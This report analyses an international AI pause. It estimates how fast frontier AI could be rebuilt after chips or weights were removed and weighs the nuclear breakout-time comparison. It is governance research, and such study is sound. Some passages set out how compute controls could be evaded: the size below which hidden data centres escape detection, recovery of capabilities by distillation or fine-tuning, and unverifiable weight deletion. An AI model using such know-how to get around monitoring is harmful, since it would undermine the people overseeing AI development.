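Others in the industry and in the White House replied that Anthropic dwells too much on worst cases. President Donald Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and meant to stay there. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that competition law might also forbid rival companies to agree on a pause. A government order or an international treaty might avoid that problem, but would need political support, which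 Trump has so far refused.

Money is another obstacle to sustaining a pause. Axios reports that about 40% of the US stock market's value is tied to expectations about AI. Investors who had paid for idle data centres would press for a restart, and so would officials who suspected China of cheating. If they succeeded, the pause would probably end suddenly, with all the chips still in place.

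## How long would it take to rebuild frontier AI after chips or models were removed?

A company that lost only its models could probably train replacements within months. If it lost its chips too, it could recover within about a year, provided factories kept making new ones. If the chip factories and their suppliers were also gone, rebuilding would take much longer, perhaps a decade or more. The shorter estimates are based on construction and sales records, while the longest is an untested judgement. All of these times could shrink, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power.

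### Data centres

Build times are the best documented of these figures. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a gigawatt data centre, which uses as much electricity as about a million US homes, takes 2.1 years to build. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks the industry through satellite images, building permits and company statements. Its dates are partly estimates, because it can see when builders clear the land but usually assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after they finish the roof.

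A year earlier, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years. The range depended on forecasts, because no site was expected to reach a gigawatt until 2026. The one-year figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI now lists Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data centre, with 1,246 megawatts of computing equipment. Smaller sites can be built faster. According to OODA Loop's *xAI’s Colossus 2*, xAI built the first Colossus, at about 300 megawatts, in 122 days.

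Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses build times to work out how much notice a country should give before it leaves an agreement that caps the computing used in training. In Finke's scenario, a country outside the agreement that has been far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. Members would want to be free to exceed the cap by the time the data centre opened, so the notice period should be no longer than construction takes. Finke cites Epoch figures of 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt build and about 4 months for the fastest frontier data centre completed so far, and recommends 4 months' notice. Most of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study require longer notice.

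The choice of four months is a judgement that assumes members can't reliably foresee or prevent the outsider's build-up, and that one data centre is enough to reach the cap. The four-month record is also for the first Colossus, which is about a third of a gigawatt. If a site big enough to reach the cap takes a year or more to build, members could accept a longer notice period, which would leave more time to persuade a country to stay.

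All of these times start from empty land and assume that chips are available. An agreement that removed only the chips would leave the buildings, cooling and power connections in place. In its 2025 announcement, Epoch AI estimated that a gigawatt of servers costs $44 billion, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware. The owner would keep most of what the other $14 billion bought and would mainly be waiting for new chips.

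### Chips

Factories could replace lost AI chips quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. With steady doubling, each period's sales slightly exceed all earlier sales combined. For example, a company that sells 1, 2, 4 and then 8 million chips has sold 15 million, and it sells 16 million in the next period. If every AI chip disappeared and production kept growing at this pace, factories would replace them all in about nine months. If production stayed at its current level, they would need a little over a year. These times are calculated from the growth rate and assume that customers could afford to buy everything again.

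A buyer with first claim on new chips would wait much less. The world had about 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and Colossus 2 has about 1.5 million. At the production rate implied by that year's figures, the world's factories could replace all of Colossus 2's chips in about a month.

Removing chips therefore gains little time unless governments also control production. The small number of companies that can make advanced chips makes this easier. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that governments could track every new chip from the factory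 to a monitored data centre, and could halt all production if tracking failed.

A halt to chip production would stop the world's stock of chips from growing, and that growth shortens the response window in Gan's model of a pause. Companies could still use the chips they had. The factories, machines and engineers would also remain, so existing manufacturers could restart much sooner than a newcomer could start.

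Countries without access to this supply chain would rebuild more slowly. As a rough indication of the difference, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Ascend chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that if countries decommissioned both the existing chips and the supply chain, including the factories, a country might need a decade or more to build what it needed. This is a judgement, though history offers some support. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that new chip-making processes have taken decades to mature. But a country repeating a known process, with some of the people who used to run it, might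 be quicker.

### Finding the chips that already exist

Anyone removing the existing chips would first have to find them. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The unit appears to be H100 equivalents, not physical chips, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100 equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world total.

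Epoch traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100 equivalents to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. In Koopmanschap and Barten's judgement, investigators could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. A million H100 equivalents is about two-thirds of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

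Tracing chips is easier because their ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. The figures that Koopmanschap and Barten used covered data centres holding only 15% of the world's chips. By September 2026 Epoch AI had raised its coverage to an estimated 44%, across 86 sites.

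At the start of an agreement, inspectors would also have to look for undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection becomes unreliable below about 10,000 H100 equivalents, which draw roughly 10 megawatts. Smaller data centres look more like ordinary commercial buildings, and there are many more of them. An earlier study estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

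The evidence for the limit is thin, since it comes from a single program that classifies satellite images. In its test, the program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may do better, and that combining several methods improves the chances of detection. The limit of 10,000 is a rough guide to what public research has managed in favourable conditions.

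### Models

A company that deleted its weights but kept its chips, data and staff could train the model again. The training run would take weeks or months. The company would already know which methods had worked, so it could skip much of the research that came before the first run.

Rebuilding might not have to start from nothing, because downloaded copies of open-weight models would survive. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at about a terabyte, small enough for an ordinary hard drive. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Even if every company deleted its closed models, which nobody can yet verify, capabilities would fall only to the level of the best open-weight model.

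That would be a fairly small step back, given the lag of 6 to 12 months that Casper and colleagues cited. Finke cites an Epoch estimate that US models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, which is relevant because the leading open-weight models that Barnett cites, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4, are both Chinese. A company with a stronger unreleased model would lose more.

If a stronger model survives somewhere, developers could rebuild with less computing through distillation, in which one model learns to copy another's outputs. Learning from the stronger model's finished answers takes far less training than learning everything from raw text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an early example, a small language model called DistilBERT. It kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 40% fewer weights, and training it took 3% of the computing used to train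 the original.

These results were measured, but on a model far simpler than today's, and the 3% excludes the cost of training the teacher. Copying a frontier model could be relatively more expensive, although the $10,000 fine-tuning of DeepSeek-V3 suggests that a developer can cheaply copy at least part of a large model's ability.

A model distilled from another usually ends up no better than the original. If all the closed models were gone, distilling an open-weight model would give a company roughly the abilities it could get by downloading it. Distillation would matter more if one company kept a copy of a closed frontier model, or went on selling access to it, because others could train on its answers to recover much of what they had lost.

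### How fast the need for computing falls

Training a model of a given ability takes less computing every year, because researchers find better algorithms and prepare better training data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They used 1,324 test results to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and then related capability to training compute:

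C = k log F + b

C is the model's capability and F is the number of operations used to train it. k measures how much extra computing raises capability, and b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computing needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). With the estimates of 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, it falls by a factor of about 6 each year.

The test results are measured, but k is estimated from only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The estimates vary so much between families that Ho and colleagues give a range from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50.

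Other estimates differ just as widely. Epoch AI published a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. Its author, who also worked on the Rosetta Stone paper, says the guess might change from day to day. Companies often don't disclose how much computing power they used, and models can do better on benchmarks than in real use.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measured how quickly the computing needed to match an already reached capability falls, which is closer to recovery. For models from 2023 to 2025, it fell 16-fold a year by the median across equally weighted capability levels, and 60-fold a year when the author weighted the levels by judgement.

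These rates matter for detection. Suppose that a training run once took 100,000 H100s, and that the need halves every six months. This is about the rate that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The same result would take 50,000 chips after 6 months, 25,000 after 12, 12,500 after 18 and 6,250 after 24. It would pass the detection limit of 10,000 at about month 20. In general:

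months to reach the limit = halving time × log₂(100,000 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 3.3 × halving time

| Estimate | Fall per year | Halving time (months) | Months to reach 10,000 chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Epoch AI estimate | About 3× | 8 | 27 | Statistical fit |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 4.6 | 15 | Statistical fit |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 3.6 | 12 | Judgement informed by several studies |
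| MIRI, median | 16× | 2.9 | 10 | Trend lines |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 2 | 7 | Trend lines with weights chosen by judgement |

The example assumes that the run still takes the same number of weeks. It also follows a fixed level of capability, so the model that fits under the limit is an old frontier model, not the newest one. A larger run would take longer to fit. One that used all of Colossus 2 would start at 150 times the limit and would need 26 months if the requirement fell tenfold each year. Newer chips can also do more computing than H100s within the same 10 megawatts.

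The computing needed to rebuild frontier AI might fall more slowly once governments had removed most of the chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured improvement may come from growth in computing rather than a steady supply of new ideas, because some methods help more in larger training runs. Epoch reports that in one of the paper's experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less computing than an older design in a very small run and 26 times less in a run 30 times as large. Developers who could no longer do large runs would get less out of such methods.

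Researchers could keep discovering algorithmic improvements after chips were removed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 improvements used in training two leading models and estimated the hardware needed to develop each. Researchers limited to eight H100s could still have developed half of them. A method can be discovered on a few chips even if it helps most on many thousands. The amount of computing needed to rebuild frontier AI would probably keep falling after the removal, but past rates are a poor guide to how fast.

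### The agreement drafted by MIRI researchers

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until it is safe. Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10²⁴, so the ban would cover new runs of that size, though people could keep using existing models.

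The limits on training compute are judgements, unlike the compute figures for existing models, which are estimated from data. Scher and colleagues set their limits low because, they say, nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities. Koopmanschap and Barten list other proposals with bans starting at 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP, up to a thousand times as high as Scher and colleagues' limits.

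The draft would also forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Satellite images could not enforce this rule on their own, because detection of undeclared sites becomes unreliable at 10,000 H100 equivalents, more than 600 times the limit. Scher and colleagues would also rely on supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, inspections and whistleblowers.

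Limits on computing alone would weaken every year. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year. At that rate, developers could train a model as capable as gpt-oss-120b within the 10²⁴ limit after about 18 months. If the yearly factor is 10, which is Epoch's best guess, it would take about 8 months. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but eventually they would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

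They would therefore also restrict research that makes general AI more capable or that undermines the monitoring. They are concerned about sudden jumps as well as slow, steady improvement. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress, and a similar jump during the agreement might come with little warning. An approach that doesn't rely on large neural networks, as deep learning does, might need far less computing from the start. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, who also worked on the draft, argues that any halt of more than a few months would probably need some limits on research.

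Enforcement would depend on knowing who does the research. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that approved training runs used only approved methods. Narrow uses such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

The authors accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Their case for doing it depends on what drives AI progress, which is unsettled. If most gains come from larger training runs, a cap on computing would prevent much of the progress by itself, and restricting research would add less. Barnett's finding about the 36 improvements strengthens the case for restricting research, since a cap strict enough to stop most work of that kind would have to cover very small groups of chips.

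Critics also worry that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and concentrate chips in a few places. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control superintelligence, which would be a greater danger to freedom. Nobody has measured either risk, and the reply will persuade only those who expect superintelligence fairly soon.

Another objection is that because the draft leaves the chips in place, a country that broke the agreement could move quickly, and others would have little time to respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this. They kept the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, which makes the agreement easier to accept. They are optimistic that good verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would make up for the shorter breakout time.

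Automation may be harder to deal with. Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's internal code. Coding is only part of research, but the more of the work existing models can do, the less a government learns by tracking a few thousand people.

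## How far does the nuclear comparison hold for AI?

The nuclear comparison holds fairly well for AI chips and poorly for model weights. Governments can count, trace and destroy chips, much as they can centrifuges. Weights are files, and anyone who has them can copy them. A breakout-time estimate can therefore be useful when a state or company would still need many chips to build a dangerous model. It is much less useful when someone already has a model that needs only a little more training.

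### A pause defined by breakout time

A forum essay from September 2026 proposes modeling an AI pause on the 2015 Iran deal. The pause would cap AI capability low enough that a skilled, well-resourced team would need at least two to three years to reach a dangerous level. The two abilities the essay treats as dangerous are improving AI without human help and enabling attacks with biological weapons.

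The author thinks it would be a mistake to ban only the dangerous level of capability, because each model speeds up work on the next. Going from 80% to 100% of the way there would take less time than going from 60% to 80%. A model at 80% might be harmless but still leave a violator so close to the threshold that inspectors could not catch the violation in time. Progress also accelerates in Gan's model of a pause. At full speed, developers take about 15 months to cover the first half of the distance and three months to cover the second, partly because better AI helps with the research and partly because they keep adding chips.

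The figure of two to three years includes a large margin for error. The author wants the true breakout time to be at least a year, since institutions react slowly and many hold their top-level meetings only annually. Governments can still act if the estimate is three years and the true time is one, but they may be too late if the estimate is one year and the true time is four months. Both examples assume the estimate is three times the true value. The error could be larger, since published estimates of how fast training methods improve differ by more than that.

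The limits could also change during the pause. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the authority in charge could order companies to delete their best permitted model and go back to the previous one. If someone released an open-weight model above the permitted level, nobody could recall it, so the authority would lower the limit on how many chips anyone may hold.

A freeze at today's level would probably leave too short a breakout time. The author believes that companies are only one to two years from AI that improves itself, and would destroy the weights of at least GPT-6 and version 5.1 of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. But deletion can't set anyone back further than the best open-weight models, which the essay puts six to eight months behind. Adding those months gives a breakout time of roughly 1.5 to 2.7 years, which may still be too short. Cutting chips could lengthen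 it, but the cuts would have to be deep. In Gan's model, research speed grows with the square root of compute, so doubling the breakout time means cutting the chips to a quarter, and tripling it means cutting them to a ninth.

The essay gives no method for estimating the breakout time. Its author wrote it quickly, before a US–Chinese summit, and says parts of it are underspecified.

### Rolling back chips, models and secrets

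Researchers at MIRI had raised many of the same issues a year earlier. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list about 400 research questions, several of them about breakout time. The idea matters most in a scenario where countries hold back each other's AI by threatening to sabotage it. Such threats work only if each country can detect and stop dangerous development before a rival finishes it. Barnett and Scher suggest three ways to give them longer:

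- **Infrastructure.** Countries could dismantle data centres, chips or chip factories. The 1922 naval treaty is a precedent, since its members destroyed existing warships.
- **Models.** If AI systems can automate AI research, breakout could be very quick even with few chips. Countries might then have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones.
- **Algorithmic secrets.** Governments could try to stop the spread of methods that let developers train powerful models with less computing.

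Barnett and Scher present these as open questions. They also distinguish several breakout times, such as the time a country would need to make a chip as good as an H100, to build a secret data centre, or to reach a given level of capability. A country that already had enough chips could be weeks away from a dangerous model even if it were years away from making its own chips.

They concede that verifying the deletion of models "appears difficult". Inspectors who watch a country ship out 100 kg of enriched uranium know that it has 100 kg less, but if they watch a company wipe its model weights, they know only that one copy is gone. To rule out other copies, they would have to search every drive that might hold one, including those of anyone who might have stolen the weights.

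Until someone solves this problem, a cautious rival will assume that the deleted model still exists and estimate the breakout time accordingly. A country could honestly delete its best models and still not be believed. Deletion would still hold back those who never had a copy, because they could no longer steal the weights or train their own models on the deleted model's answers. If the country also gave up most of its chips, it could still run a hidden model but could not run many copies of it to do research.

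### Chips, uranium and weights

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares an AI chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. Training turns data into a model, much as enrichment turns natural uranium into reactor fuel or bomb material. The Iran deal limited both centrifuges and enriched uranium, and the forum essay proposes corresponding limits on chips and models.

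The comparison works best for the machines. Chips are physical objects with serial numbers, and their supply chain is even more concentrated than that of nuclear equipment. According to Sastry and colleagues, each type of equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas a single company performs some steps in making chips. According to the forum essay, ASML makes only about 60 of its most advanced chip-printing machines a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, and they depend on optics from one German company, Carl Zeiss.

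Inspection might also be affordable. Baker's rough calculation in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that inspecting the most advanced chips could cost less than the IAEA's nuclear inspections and would cost at most ten times as much.

Chips are harder to monitor than uranium in other ways. They are not radioactive, so border guards can't detect them with the instruments they use for nuclear material. Large stocks of chips already exist, and outsiders know where only some of them are. Inspectors in Iran started with the much smaller job of counting one country's centrifuges.

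The comparison is much weaker for the product. Iran had to enrich every kilogram of uranium separately, but a company that has trained one model can make a thousand copies for almost nothing. Sastry and colleagues find no clear nuclear parallel to the release of a model's weights. Countries have obtained information about bomb design and still failed to build a bomb, whereas someone with moderate skill who downloads a model's weights can use the model without repeating the training.

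| | Enriched uranium | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making more | Takes more enrichment | Takes a specialised factory | Takes a copy command |
| Tracing | Inspectors can weigh it and detect its radiation | Inspectors can use sales records, serial numbers and site visits | A file that fits on a hard drive |
| Effect on later work | Saves some of the remaining enrichment | Speeds up research and training | Speeds up research on the next model |
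| Proving removal | Inspectors can weigh it as it leaves | Inspectors can watch its destruction | Nobody can yet show that no copy remains |

The forum essay says that half a bomb's worth of enriched uranium does not speed up production of the other half. Partly enriched uranium still brings a state closer to a bomb because some of the enrichment is already done, which is why the Iran deal capped the stock. A better AI model, however, both brings a company closer to the threshold and helps it cover the remaining distance faster. Small errors in measuring the permitted level of capability could therefore produce large errors in estimates of the breakout time.

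### What counts as crossing the line?

Nuclear analysts chose their threshold partly by convention, but anyone with the right instruments can check how much uranium a state has and how enriched it is.

There are several measures of AI progress, but no agreed dangerous level on any of them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) argues that governments should treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, and reports a correlation of more than 95% between the compute used on a model and its benchmark scores. If that holds, inspectors could roughly measure the gap between permitted and forbidden models by counting operations. But the correlation doesn't show which score is dangerous, and better algorithms keep reducing the operations needed to reach any given score.

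The two dangers in the forum essay may also have very different breakout times. Nobody has shown that AI can improve itself without people, but in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their models would help novices with biological weapons. A government worried mainly about such weapons might conclude that the permitted level is already too high.

Gan's calculations for two countries with equally good models use the same chips and models in every case, and they show how much the definition of a decisive advantage matters. If a country gains a decisive advantage as soon as it moves ahead, the breakout time is zero and no amount of inspection can deter cheating. If it needs a lead equal to six months of full-speed development, the breakout time is still too short for an agreement to start. If it needs a 12-month lead, cooperation can last until month 12.4 of the pause, and if it needs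 an 18-month lead, cooperation can last until month 22.8.

### The critics and their replies

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that nuclear policy is a poor starting point because AI is a general-purpose technology, governments can't control any of its inputs as they control uranium, and its value to a state grows gradually. Having even one crude bomb changes how other countries treat a state, whereas a slightly better model is only slightly more useful. On the control of inputs, the commentary cites large-scale chip smuggling into China and predicts that Chinese companies will eventually catch up in chipmaking.

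In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept that both technologies depend on scarce physical inputs but think the differences matter more. A country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so inspectors can police the boundary between civilian and military use. AI models have no such boundary, since the same system might help one person design a drug and another make a poison. Klyman and Piliero also stress how many private actors are involved in AI. In 2023, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. They would rather constrain what states do with AI, for instance through a joint US–Chinese statement agreeing to limit its use in influence operations.

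Commercial incentives make restraint even harder for AI. *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen*, another forum essay, points out that companies did not sell nuclear weapons for profit during the Cold War, and that states eventually had no reason to make their bombs more powerful. More capable AI models, by contrast, keep bringing in more money.

These objections are stronger against a plan to stop the spread of AI permanently than against a breakout-time agreement, which only has to keep violators far enough from dangerous capabilities that others have time to respond. The AI Frontiers commentary accepts that export controls give a country "a window of time before competitors catch up", and a breakout-time estimate is meant to measure such a window. The commentary also allows that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage, though it calls the idea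 ambiguous and unproven. Such an advantage would give AI a threshold more like the bomb's.

The number of private actors makes existing AI models hard to control. It matters less for the largest training runs, because a few American companies hold most of the world's AI computing power. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests that the United States and China could give human auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies without waiting for new monitoring technology.

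A post by the same authors introducing that article responds to the worry about secret sites by arguing that states find it very hard to hide enrichment plants. When a state refuses to let inspectors in, the post says, others put pressure on it or even destroy the plant, and it proposes the same treatment for a data centre that is closed to inspectors. The nuclear record is less reassuring. North Korea's advanced centrifuge plant came as a surprise, and Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed sites since the attacks of June 2025. A threat to bomb may persuade a state to admit inspectors, but an actual attack can leave outsiders knowing less about its nuclear programme.

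Anthropic supports a coordinated pause but sees large differences between it and nuclear arms control. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company as saying that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". The company also warned that nuclear inspection systems took decades to build and that there will not be that much time with AI.

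A middle position is to borrow the rules of nuclear agreements without expecting the same power to enforce them. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, recommends red lines, declared thresholds, crisis channels and verification where possible. This seems right for chips, where verification is at least feasible, but a declared threshold for weights would rest largely on trust.

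### Does the comparison work for a single model?

The difficulty of restoring a removed capability to a single model resembles a nuclear breakout time. Both reflect how much work it takes to get from a permitted state to a forbidden one, and both depend on the fastest method available. But a breakout time is meant to give other people a chance to respond, and they usually have no such chance with an open-weight model.

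Nobody inspects the computers of people who download models. If no one notices the retraining, no one can respond to it, however long it takes. Recovering a capability often takes closer to an hour than a year. The longest fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance*, on models trained without most of the dangerous material, took about ten hours on one chip. Even a regulator who learned of such a run immediately would struggle to stop it.

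A government that discovers a violation by Iran can demand that Iran ship out uranium or switch off centrifuges, but a developer that discovers a weakness in a released model can't put the model back under limits. A breakout estimate for Iran also concerns only one state, while the effort needed to restore a removed capability to an open-weight model matters for everyone who has a copy, and only one of them has to succeed and share the result.

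For open weights, then, making a removed capability harder to recover does more to exclude people with less money, skill or data than to provide a warning period. Excluding them may still be quite valuable. The developer can best respond before release, while it can still fix the model or withhold the weights. The nuclear comparison works better for a closed model, because a company that can monitor its customers and cut them off has time to respond, as long as nobody steals the weights.

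### When would an estimate be informative?

A breakout-time estimate for AI would need a threshold that both sides could test, such as a stated score on an agreed set of tasks. It should start from the strongest model a violator could plausibly have, including open-weight models and any model whose deletion nobody has verified. It should also assume the fastest known route to that threshold, so if further training of an existing model is enough, the estimate should not be based on the time needed to train a new one from scratch.

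Estimators would have to know roughly how many chips the violator could use, including hidden ones, and update the figure as chips and methods improve. If the computing required for a given capability falls as fast as some researchers think, they would need to update it every few months. A single number agreed at the start of a five-year pause would soon be misleading.

The estimate of breakout time need not be precise if inspectors are quick. Suppose analysts put it at two years but could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, so the true figure is between eight months and six years. If inspectors would notice a violation within two months and governments could stop it within another four, even eight months is enough. But if inspectors would need a year to notice, analysts couldn't tell from the same estimate whether anyone could respond in time.
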